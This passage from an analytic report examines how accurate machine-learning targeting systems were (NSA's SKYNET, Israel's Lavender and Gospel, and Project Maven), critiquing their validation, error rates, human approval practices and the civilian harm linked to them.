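Precision depends on how many couriers were in the pool, which nobody knew. If there were 100, the forest with extra data would flag 50 of them along with the 4,400 others, for a precision of about 1% and a lift of about 6,000. Without the extra data, precision would be 0.05%.

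The miss rate is even less certain than the false alarm rate. A model that finds four of seven couriers might find anywhere from 18% to 90% of new ones, even if the seven are typical of the rest. Fitting weights to 80 features would take at least 1,200 couriers by Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 cases per input. His estimate was for simple weighted formulas, and a random forest can ignore features that don't help, but seven cases give it little basis for choosing which to ignore. The analysts also tried forests on all the features and on outgoing calls only, but their results table gives only the outgoing version. If they chose it because it did better on the same seven couriers, the published miss rate is too low.

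### Who was at the top of the list

The analysts then ran the forests on all 55 million selectors. They could not check who was a courier, so they counted how many of the highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA was monitoring them.

| | Expected by chance | Random forest | Random forest with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already monitored, top 100 | 0.13 | 1 | 6 |
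| Lift, top 100 | 1 | about 8 | 46 |
| Already monitored, top 500 | 0.64 | 5 | 21 |
| Lift, top 500 | 1 | about 8 | 33 |

The single hit in the original forest's top 100 is weak evidence, because about one in eight random draws of 100 phones would contain at least one monitored phone. The other counts are far too high to be luck. The analysts highlighted the 46-fold improvement and wrote that the 21 monitored phones suggested they were "on the right track".

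Still, even with a lift of 46, 94 of the top 100 phones had no confirmation of any kind. Some of their owners may have been couriers the NSA had not yet noticed, whom the search was meant to find. The analysts reported that many of the unmonitored phones had "interesting travel patterns", but this confirms little, because the random forest had selected phones for courier-like behaviour.

Monitoring also doesn't prove that the other six belonged to couriers. The chance figures imply that the NSA was already monitoring roughly 70,000 of the 55 million selectors, and very few of those can have belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's leadership. The Intercept reported that the visible part of the list includes people described as affiliated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Inter-Services Intelligence, Pakistan's spy agency, and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". An American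 agency might well want to listen to a Pakistani intelligence officer, but in a search for couriers he is a false alarm. The count therefore measures how much the forest's results overlapped with the selectors the NSA was already monitoring.

The extra training data may have inflated even that agreement. The added numbers came from intelligence reports, so the NSA was probably already monitoring many of them. The analysts did not report whether they removed those numbers before counting. If they didn't, some of the rise from 5 monitored phones to 21 could come from phones the forest was trained on, a form of leakage.

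### The travel rule nobody tested

None of these figures shows how much the forest gained over a simple rule, because the analysts reported no test of one. One slide counts the mobile cells each phone had visited and concludes that couriers "travel more often than typical Pakistani selectors". An obvious rule to test was ranking all 55 million phones by that count. It would probably have put lorry drivers and travelling salesmen at the top, but the test would have shown how much of the forest's performance came from travel alone.

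The NSA also had more specific rules in use. A companion presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), subtitled "Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics", lists questions that analysts ran against the same kind of records. Some drew on a courier route that the targets themselves had described. They included:

- who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month;
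- who went to or from Peshawar every other Sunday;
- which phones only received calls;
- which users often swapped SIM cards or handsets, or switched their phones off;
- which travellers were one or two contacts away from a known suspect.

The same catalogue of methods also includes "courier machine learning models". A sample report lists phones that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore from 1 to 4 November 2011, with their monitored contacts and notes such as "low-use".

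To run a fair test, the analysts could therefore have taken every phone that made the Peshawar–Lahore trip, ranked them by how many of the other signs they showed, and counted the monitored phones in the top 100. A count of five would have meant that the forest's six added very little, while a count of zero would have made the case for machine learning much stronger. Combining two conditions can also narrow a list quickly. If, say, 1% of phones made the trip and one in 50 of those only received calls, a rule requiring both would flag 11,000 phones, or 0.02% of the pool, which is between the false alarm rates of the two forests. It is unknown whether the rule would also have caught half the couriers.

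These rules could also use contacts with known suspects, which the analysts had kept out of the random forest. In practice, the alternative to the forest was a rule that used more information, with a person reviewing its results. The companion slides describe analysts looking for common meeting places, listing the phones present when a suspected courier arrived, and checking for shared contacts and handsets. A "human in the loop" was to evaluate and prioritise the results.

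### Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts illustrated the forest's results with a slide about Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore "probably" belonged to him. The slide shows his photograph and a number from the American terrorism watch list, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera.

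Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group when The Intercept reached him. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received tapes of his messages for broadcast, and he said meeting such people was a normal part of his job. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called him "a first class journalist". The Committee to Protect Journalists (2015) objected that the NSA was treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. Letters from bin Laden's house support Zaidan's account. They show that bin Laden wanted to influence a documentary Zaidan was making, but only indirectly, and worried that someone might hide a tracking chip in the journalist's belongings. The slides contain no evidence for the al-Qaeda label, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it.

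The random forest found people who move and call like couriers, as its designers had trained it to do. A reporter who travels to meet militants and then returns to the city produces much the same phone records, and more records of the same kind would not separate the two. The analysts already knew the reporter's occupation, which might have distinguished him from a courier.

Zaidan's watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on him, so his case does not show that the forest identified a previously unknown suspect. If his phone was among the 21 that the NSA was already monitoring, that earlier suspicion counted as evidence that the forest worked.

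Zaidan feared the label. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," he said in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015). He also pointed out that he lived openly in Islamabad, where American officials could have come and asked him. By August 2026 he was media adviser to Syria's president, according to *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch* (Eyon, 2026).

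### The 2016 dispute over drone deaths

In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in Ars Technica, a technology publication, that the programme might be killing thousands of innocent people. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises their argument that American drones had killed an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, that the US government had classified most of them as extremists, and that the NSA's method of identifying extremists was unsound.

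For the last point they relied on Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He called the NSA's results "ridiculously optimistic". Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his two main objections, that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the NSA's assessment of the model was worthless if it had used the same records for both. He was milder with SC Magazine, telling it that random forests were a good algorithm but that the NSA had trained its model on insufficient and unrepresentative data and had not properly validated it.

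Ball was right about the number of examples. His objection about reusing records applies only in part, because the analysts held each courier out of training before scoring him. But they did not report whether they had also trained the forest on the 100,000 ordinary phones in the test. If they had, those phones were already labelled innocent in its training data, and the false alarm rates of 0.18% and 0.008% are too low. The run on 55 million selectors is some reassurance, since nearly all of those phones were new to the forest and it still found more monitored ones than chance would, but that run gave no false alarm rate. The slides fit what Ball later told Crider (2019) for *The World According to Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*, that machine learning is "pretty good" at picking rare items out of a huge pool but produces many false positives.

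The claim about deaths is much weaker. In a Guardian reply, Martin Robbins questioned whether and how anyone had used the scores to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reviewed the dispute and judged it unlikely that the programme selected targets alone, and more likely that it was one of several sources that analysts and commanders weighed. The dates also count against the claim, because the death toll begins in 2004, while the slides date from June 2012 and describe their findings as preliminary. The original forest would also have wrongly flagged 99,000 phones, about 25 times the highest estimate of everyone killed by drones in Pakistan, so the government cannot have been striking everyone above that threshold.

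This does not rule out a smaller role. Hayden, who had run the NSA and then the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", although he was not speaking of this programme. A high score could have put a man under surveillance, and analysts could then have read his movements as signs of militancy and nominated him for a signature strike. Just Security warned that investing heavily in tools for finding targets, and much less in verifying civilians, could weaken the presumption that an unknown person is a civilian.

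In 2017 Zaidan sued the American government, arguing that his place in the SKYNET results meant he was also on its list of people to kill. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim the following year (*Zaidan v. Trump*). The judge accepted for the purposes of the case that Zaidan's name was on a SKYNET list, but called the link to a kill list "mere speculation", because Zaidan had not alleged that a drone had struck or targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. The judge let his fellow plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue because Kareem had survived five airstrikes in Syria within three months. An appeals court dismissed Kareem's claim too in January 2021 (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

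## Lavender and the listing of suspected militants in Gaza

The NSA looked for a handful of couriers and had seven examples to learn from. The Israeli army reportedly used a similar method in Gaza to list tens of thousands of rank-and-file fighters. On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 240 hostages. In the first weeks of the war that followed, a program called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024).

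Yuval Abraham wrote the report for two Israeli news sites, +972 Magazine and Local Call, after speaking to six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers are anonymous, but +972 shared their accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, noted that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

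Before the war, the army reserved strikes on people in their homes for senior commanders. An officer had to confirm the man's rank, find his address and contact details, and learn when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army declared every member of Hamas's armed wing a target for such strikes, whatever his rank. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army did not know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

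### Colonel Yoav's account of an earlier tool

In early 2023 an officer identified as Colonel Yoav described a related tool at a conference at Tel Aviv University. He commanded the artificial intelligence centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch. The tool took a list of people the unit had already incriminated and found other "dangerous people". Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reported his claim that the tool did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. Ynetnews reported the same talk but put the old effort at "hundreds of hours". That is far less work, since 200 investigators working 40 hours a week would put in 24,000 hours in three weeks.

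Yoav also said that digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the ten-day war of May 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* quotes him as saying that producing that many had at times taken almost a year. The wartime rate of about 20 targets a day was therefore roughly 35 times that pace. His unit updated the system about 150 times during the fighting.

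His evidence of accuracy was much weaker. He said the unit had used the tools to target at least two Hamas commanders, one from a missile squad and one from an anti-tank unit. Two successes show that the method can work, but not what share of the other 198 targets were correctly identified.

Nobody has shown that Yoav's tool was Lavender. A later article in The Jerusalem Post, citing three people who spoke to The Washington Post, dates Lavender to 2020, early enough to have been used in the 2021 war. Abraham's sources said the army developed it to create human targets in the war that began in 2023. The two programs may be the same, or one may have been developed from the other.

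### How a list of members becomes a score

According to Abraham's sources, the army trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the threshold above which a person became a potential target.

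The Washington Post's sources said that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address or phone number. A 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, gives the same examples in its guide to building a "target machine". Its author, "Brigadier General Y.S.", was the commander of Unit 8200, according to Abraham. He argued that such a machine would remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

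Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview about it, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak listed data Israel holds on Gaza, including phone locations, payments, video footage and family relations. He also said Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, a method of finding people who resemble known members. Yoav had said his own tool used this method, so it is reasonable to guess that Lavender does too, but this has not been established.

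The method has a weakness that matters for a score of this kind. In its textbook form, the program first estimates how likely a person with given features is to be on the list of known members. It then corrects for the members who are missing from the list:

probability of membership = probability of being on the list ÷ share of all members on the list

Suppose the army has 5,000 members on file and believes there are 40,000 in all, so its list covers one in eight. A man whose features give him a 10% chance of being on the list then has an 80% chance of being a member. If there are really only 20,000 members, the list covers one in four, and the same data imply a 40% chance that he is a member.

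The formula also assumes that the known members are a random sample of all members. B. said they were not, because the army had tracked commanders and neglected the junior ranks. A model trained on commanders may give high scores to people who organise and make many calls, and low scores to a fighter who stays off the phone.

Nobody has published Lavender's formula. *Data-driven deaths* (2025), in The National, claims that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with confidence levels as low as 80%. If the scores were well calibrated, one in five of the people right at that threshold would be innocent, and a smaller share of those above it. Otherwise, an 80% score might correspond to almost any error rate.

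### The approval and the army's reply

At first officers used Lavender's lists only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. Abraham reports that the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen a name.

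Before authorising a strike on a junior suspect, an officer's only remaining check was to confirm that the suspect was male, because the armed wings have no women. B. checked dozens of names a day, spending about 20 seconds on each. *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024) quotes him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds a name, one person working 40 hours a week could check all 37,000 names in about five weeks.

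Checking that the target was male would have let an officer catch the mistake if the program had marked a woman because she was carrying her husband's phone, but it could not catch a wrongly marked man. The check amounted to the "military-aged male" rule once used for drone strikes, without the age limit. One source said that most fighters were over 17 but that being over 17 was not a condition, and that Lavender had marked some minors.

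The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a written reply to The Guardian. It denied using artificial intelligence to pick out militants or predict who is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, not a list of people the army has confirmed as lawful targets. Army directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target.

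Part of the army's statement can be true alongside the officers' testimony, because the army described its directives and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because Yoav had publicly described a tool for finding dangerous people a year earlier. The army might have stopped using the tool, or might not regard a ranking by resemblance as a prediction. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

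### Testing the 90% figure

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who belonged to neither group. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.6% to 13.4% around a 10% error rate, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

A more serious problem is that the sample and the 37,000 probably come from different lists. The staff took their sample about two weeks into the war. The 37,000 was a peak, and B. said the number changed constantly because it depended on where officers set the threshold for a Hamas operative. When they ran short of targets, they lowered it. The names this added have lower scores, so more of them are likely to be wrong.

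An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the staff drew their sample from a list of 20,000 names, of which 18,000 were correct, and officers then lowered the threshold and added another 17,000, of which 60% were correct. The longer list would have 28,200 correct names and 8,800 wrong ones, a precision of 76%. Applying the original 90% to this list would give an estimate of only 3,700 wrong names, less than half the true number.

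As far as anyone has disclosed, the check also did not use independent evidence of who was a militant. Intelligence staff judged the sample, and nobody has published what evidence they used or whether they saw Lavender's score first. If they looked at the same intercepted calls and phone records as the program, they would have tended to repeat its mistakes. The 90% therefore measures how often army analysts agreed with the program, which may be higher or lower than the share of names that were right. Captured membership rolls or payroll records would have been a better test.

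Their agreement depended on what they meant by a member. One source asked whether a man who helps Hamas but receives no salary from it, or one who left years ago, counts as an operative. Another, who had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender, said they used the term loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry and civil defence workers in the training data. He objected that the program would then look for people who communicated like civil servants. B. said that when the army used a broader definition, the program listed civil defence staff and police officers who helped the Hamas government but posed no danger to soldiers.

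If the analysts who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a policeman as a correct result. If 5,000 of the 33,300 supposedly correct names were police or civil defence workers, a definition limited to fighters would lower precision from 90% to 76% and raise the number of wrong names from 3,700 to 8,700, with no change to the list. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* likewise describes the 10% as an error rate by the system's "own lax criteria".

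The check covered only people on the list, so it gives no miss rate either.

### Were there 33,300 militants to find?

A precision of 90% means that 33,300 of the 37,000 names were correct, which is possible only if Gaza had at least that many militants. Most prewar estimates put the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad at between 25,000 and a little over 40,000 men combined, depending on who was counting and whom they included.

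The same numbers give Lavender's lift over picking adult men in Gaza at random. Slightly under half of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are children, which leaves about 600,000 adult men. The table shows what different numbers of militants would imply for a list of 37,000, ignoring the minors on it.

| Militants in Gaza | Base rate among adult men | Highest possible precision | Share of militants found at 90% precision | Lift at 90% precision |
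|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.3% | 54% | impossible | – |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 81% | impossible | – |
| 35,000 | 5.8% | 95% | 95% | 15 |
| 40,000 | 6.7% | 100% | 83% | 13.5 |
| 50,000 | 8.3% | 100% | 67% | 11 |

If there were 30,000 militants, a list this long would contain at least 7,000 wrong names even if the program found every militant. With 35,000, Lavender would have had to find 95% of a clandestine organisation to match the reported figure, although the army had not been tracking its junior members. The figure is plausible only if the two groups had about 40,000 members or more, or if "member" included police officers and other government employees. With 40,000, Lavender would have had a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of about 0.7%.

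A lift of 11 to 15 is not comparable with the 46 that the NSA's random forest achieved in its top 100, because militants were much more common among Gaza's men than monitored phones were in Pakistan, which limits the lift any method can reach. No list of 37,000 drawn from 600,000 men can have a lift above about 16. If the 90% figure is roughly right, Lavender did much better than random choice. The check of several hundred names is also more than most targeting programs are known to have had.

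### The missing comparison with a checklist

The army has not published a comparison between Lavender and a simple rule, and none of Abraham's sources described one. Such a comparison would not have been hard to make. Staff could have given each man one point for each of a few signs, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, regularly calling two or more known militants, or having worked at a known Hamas site. They could then have taken the highest-scoring men, as many as Lavender had flagged, and manually checked a random 300 of them. Samples of that size are large enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80%.

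If the checklist had scored 80%, machine learning would have halved the number of wrong names, a real gain when lives are at stake. If it had scored 90%, the army's officers would have had a list they could understand and correct. For example, they could have seen that all of a man's points came from his brother's phone.

Some of the signs in the commander's book would also have lost their value as soon as the war began. Changing phones and addresses may distinguish a militant in peacetime. But in October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war. A civilian family that had fled twice would have shown both signs. A yearbook article from IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, recommends continuous reassessment to prevent this kind of "model drift".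 It argues that AI could in theory make targeting more accurate by giving analysts a fuller picture of each target, but that the army's operating procedures determine whether it does.

B. also preferred the program to a human because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said the machine did the job coldly. A points scale on paper would have the same advantage, because a desire for revenge wouldn't affect its scores.

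The usual human baseline is also missing for most junior members, because there was no earlier list of them to improve on. For senior commanders, the alternative to Lavender was a file that an officer had built up over weeks. If the officers' accounts are right, the program's main effect was to make a new class of people into targets, at a scale the old procedure could not have handled.

### The Gospel and the supply of targets

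The army used a separate system, the Gospel, to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Unit 8200 developed it, and it won an innovation award in 2020, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said the army had previously produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day once it was activated in the 2021 war. Taken literally, those figures are a 730-fold increase. Abraham had cited them in an earlier investigation, published in November 2023.

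The figures also measure only throughput. Kochavi did not say how many of the 100 turned out to have a military use, and an observer usually has to infer a building's function. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that the army's stock of prepared targets ran low early in the war and that the Gospel quickly supplied hundreds more, which let the bombing continue without a pause. By mid-December 2023 the army said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, or over 300 a day.

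Officers described the same demand for names. B. said that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets, and that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when too few people scored high enough. RUSI's commentary concluded that the army's use of AI had been "more about speed than accuracy". The testimony supports that conclusion for the first weeks of the war. Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because most of the homes were already damaged or destroyed.

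### "Where's Daddy?" and the errors after identification

Even when a name on Lavender's list was correct, the army still had to locate the right man. It used several automated tools to track thousands of people at once and alert an officer when one of them entered his family home. Human Rights Watch describes one of these tools, "Where's Daddy?", as software that "purports" to determine when a target is in a particular location.

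Officers first entered several thousand names, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and its anti-tank units. One source said that within weeks they had added everyone Lavender marked. Another said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to someone else, such as "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", as quoted by Common Dreams. B. said this happened often, and that the man with the phone would die in his house with his family. If the analysts who checked the sample asked only whether a name belonged to a Hamas member, they would have missed every error of this kind.

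Delays between locating a target and bombing caused further errors. One source recalled a target who was at home at eight in the evening but had moved his family to another house by the time the air force bombed the building at three in the morning. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a private home where nobody had checked again that the target was inside, and he turned out to be absent.

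The errors compound, even when each step seems fairly reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the names are right, that the right man has the phone in 90% of those cases, and that he is still at home when the bomb lands in 85% of those. The strike would then reach a real member about 69% of the time.

The army could have measured this as it had in earlier wars, when it listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to find out whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. The sources said the army dropped this assessment for junior suspects to save time, and that they often did not know whether the target had been killed. Without the assessment, they could not learn that a phone had changed hands, and nobody could update the 90% figure with results from the strikes.

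In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for expected civilian deaths. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* (2026) that in many cases the target was not present. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that interviewees also described locating people through hacked phones. The film strengthens the evidence, since 24 people are harder to dismiss than six, but it is not independent confirmation because it grew out of the same investigations, in which the directors had already published some of the testimony.

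### Permitted civilian deaths

Most of the civilians in these accounts died because of decisions unrelated to how targets were identified. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant that Lavender had marked. It had previously allowed none for targets of that rank. On several occasions it allowed more than 100 for a senior commander, and it authorised about 300 in a strike on Ayman Nofal, who led a Hamas brigade. The army denies using blanket limits and says it cancels strikes whose expected civilian harm is excessive.

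One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians in it. If 100 strikes hit such houses, everyone inside dies, and 10% of the targets are wrongly identified, the totals are:

- with the errors, 90 militants and 1,010 civilians;
- with a perfect list of 100 militants, 100 militants and 1,000 civilians;
- with the ten wrong names removed and not replaced, 90 militants and 900 civilians.

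Perfect identification by Lavender would therefore have lowered civilian deaths by 1% if the army had still carried out as many strikes, and by 11% if it had carried out fewer. Prohibiting strikes on junior members in their family homes would have prevented nearly all of the deaths.

The estimate of how many civilians were in a house was also prone to error. Software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had gone, a house of ten was counted as holding five. The sources said the army did not watch the houses to check, and one recalled bombing a building where several families were hiding without the army's knowledge. Displaced people tend to gather in the houses that remain, so the figure for a particular house can be far too low even when the neighbourhood average is right.

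The army also generally used unguided bombs on junior suspects, which brought down the whole house. One officer explained that the army did not want to waste expensive munitions on unimportant people. In its reply, the army said that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft systems calculate the release point for the others. United Nations figures for the first month show that more than half of the dead, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families. That pattern is consistent with strikes on homes, regardless of who was on the list.

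Abraham and Szor conclude that the army killed civilians intentionally. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, writes that the film challenges the official account by presenting mass civilian deaths as routinely built into targeting decisions. The army says it directs strikes only at military targets. Whether using the machine made such strikes easier to defend legally is a separate question from whether it correctly identified militants.

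Graham-Harrison and Abraham (2025) reported that, of the 53,000 Palestinians killed, a classified Israeli military database from May 2025 identified only 17% as fighters. This figure does not measure the precision of Lavender or of any other list, because the dead include people killed in ground fighting and in strikes on buildings, and the database may omit fighters whom the army could not name. If every strike had killed one correctly identified militant and ten civilians, fighters would have made up only 9% of the dead, so the two kinds of harm need to be kept apart.

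## Maven's image recognition compared with human analysts

Lavender scored people for membership of a clandestine organisation, which is hard to check. Project Maven, an American military programme, started with the easier problem of finding objects in pictures. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes one case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on it.

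The name "Maven" now covers two products. Maven's detection models are trained on labelled examples to mark vehicles, buildings and people in drone video and satellite images. Maven Smart System, built mostly by the data company Palantir, is a software platform that shows those detections on a map alongside radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A user can select a target on the map, compare the available weapons by distance and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

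Only the detection models do the work of an image analyst. The platform could make targeting much faster even if people still found every target by eye.

### Recognising a vehicle and judging who is in it

When a model labels part of a picture "truck", people can check the label by looking at the picture again, finding a sharper one or driving to the spot. An army can also park 50 trucks at recorded locations, hide some of them, and compare what a model and a team of analysts each find with the record. This gives a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each. Neither the NSA nor the Israeli army had such ground truth for the people on their lists.

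The US Army could run such tests in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, where the 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, practises finding, choosing and firing at targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the exercises begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. In one exercise, soldiers used a rocket to destroy a tank that a program had located and identified, the first such hit in the Army's history, according to a Bloomberg account quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

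In war, unlike on a practice range, correctly labeling a vehicle often doesn't establish that it is a legitimate target. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's models detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

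In a test of image recognition, this detection would count as a success for the model and a miss for the humans. If Barakat's account is true, the detection also led to the deaths of two farm workers whom the military would otherwise have overlooked. The model had no information about who was in the vehicle, and the people who had to make that judgment had very little time.

### The 60% and 84% figures

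The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Army tests that Bloomberg reported on in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The models were trained mainly on desert scenes and did worse elsewhere. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hindered them, and that even in desert their accuracy could fall below 30% after the weather had changed the landscape.

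Other published figures are hard to reconcile with these. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after the first combat trials began in December 2017. But Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that Manson's book puts the first generation of models below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. The figures probably differ because the tests used different objects, landscapes and definitions of success, rather than because the models got worse between 2017 and 2024.

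Nobody has published how the 2024 test worked, including details that could change what its results mean, such as whether the Army counted objects or single frames of video. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first models assessed each frame separately, so their labels flickered. If a model detects a truck in 60% of frames and its errors are independent, it will detect the truck at least once in five frames 99% of the time. In practice, a truck under a tree is likely to be hard to see in all five frames, so counting objects instead of frames would raise the detection rate by less than this.

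The false alarm rate is also missing, and two models that both identify 60% of tanks can differ widely in precision, the share of their detections that are correct. Suppose engineers divide a satellite image into a million patches, 100 of which contain a tank, and a model finds 60 of them. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the empty patches, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and its precision is about 6%. If it wrongly flags only 0.001%, it raises about ten, and its precision is about 86%.

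It is also unknown how many objects were in the test, how long the analysts had for each picture, and whether they saw the same pictures as the model. If the analysts and the model were each tested on 50 objects, the 24-point gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The most useful result would have been the score of analysts working with the model's labels, since that is how the Army uses Maven, but no such score is public.

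### Why a less accurate model can still find more

If the figures are roughly right, human analysts in 2024 were clearly better than Maven at recognising objects in the images they viewed, but they could view only a small part of the imagery. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's pictures from its satellites. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

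Suppose 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly over a day's imagery and analysts have time to view a tenth of it. They see 100 vehicles and recognise 84. A model that scans all the imagery marks 600 of the vehicles. If the analysts check only what the model marked and again recognise 84% of the vehicles, they find 504, six times as many. They have time to check it all only if the marked patches, including false alarms, make up no more than a tenth of the imagery.

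But analysts choose pictures by a simple rule, not at random. They look first at roads, depots and known bases. If the tenth of the pictures they choose contains 60% of the vehicles, they will recognise 504 vehicles without the model, the same number as with it. The gain from machine learning therefore depends on how well experienced staff can guess where to look. It should be large for a mobile launcher that could be anywhere in a desert and small for tanks in a known barracks.

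### Newer figures, mostly about speed

The 2024 accuracy figures are now out of date. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles with soldiers who tested each version. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse when the weather changed and got the developers to improve it. No newer comparison with human analysts appears to be public. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the detection models, announced formal criteria for evaluating such models and said it had accredited two, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. The NGA must therefore have measured their accuracy, but it does not seem to have published the scores.

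Officials have mostly published figures on speed and volume. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the programme's measure of a good year is "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models turn new images into detections, and this had improved by 80% in a year. Faster models are useful, but these figures don't measure how reliable the models' labels are.

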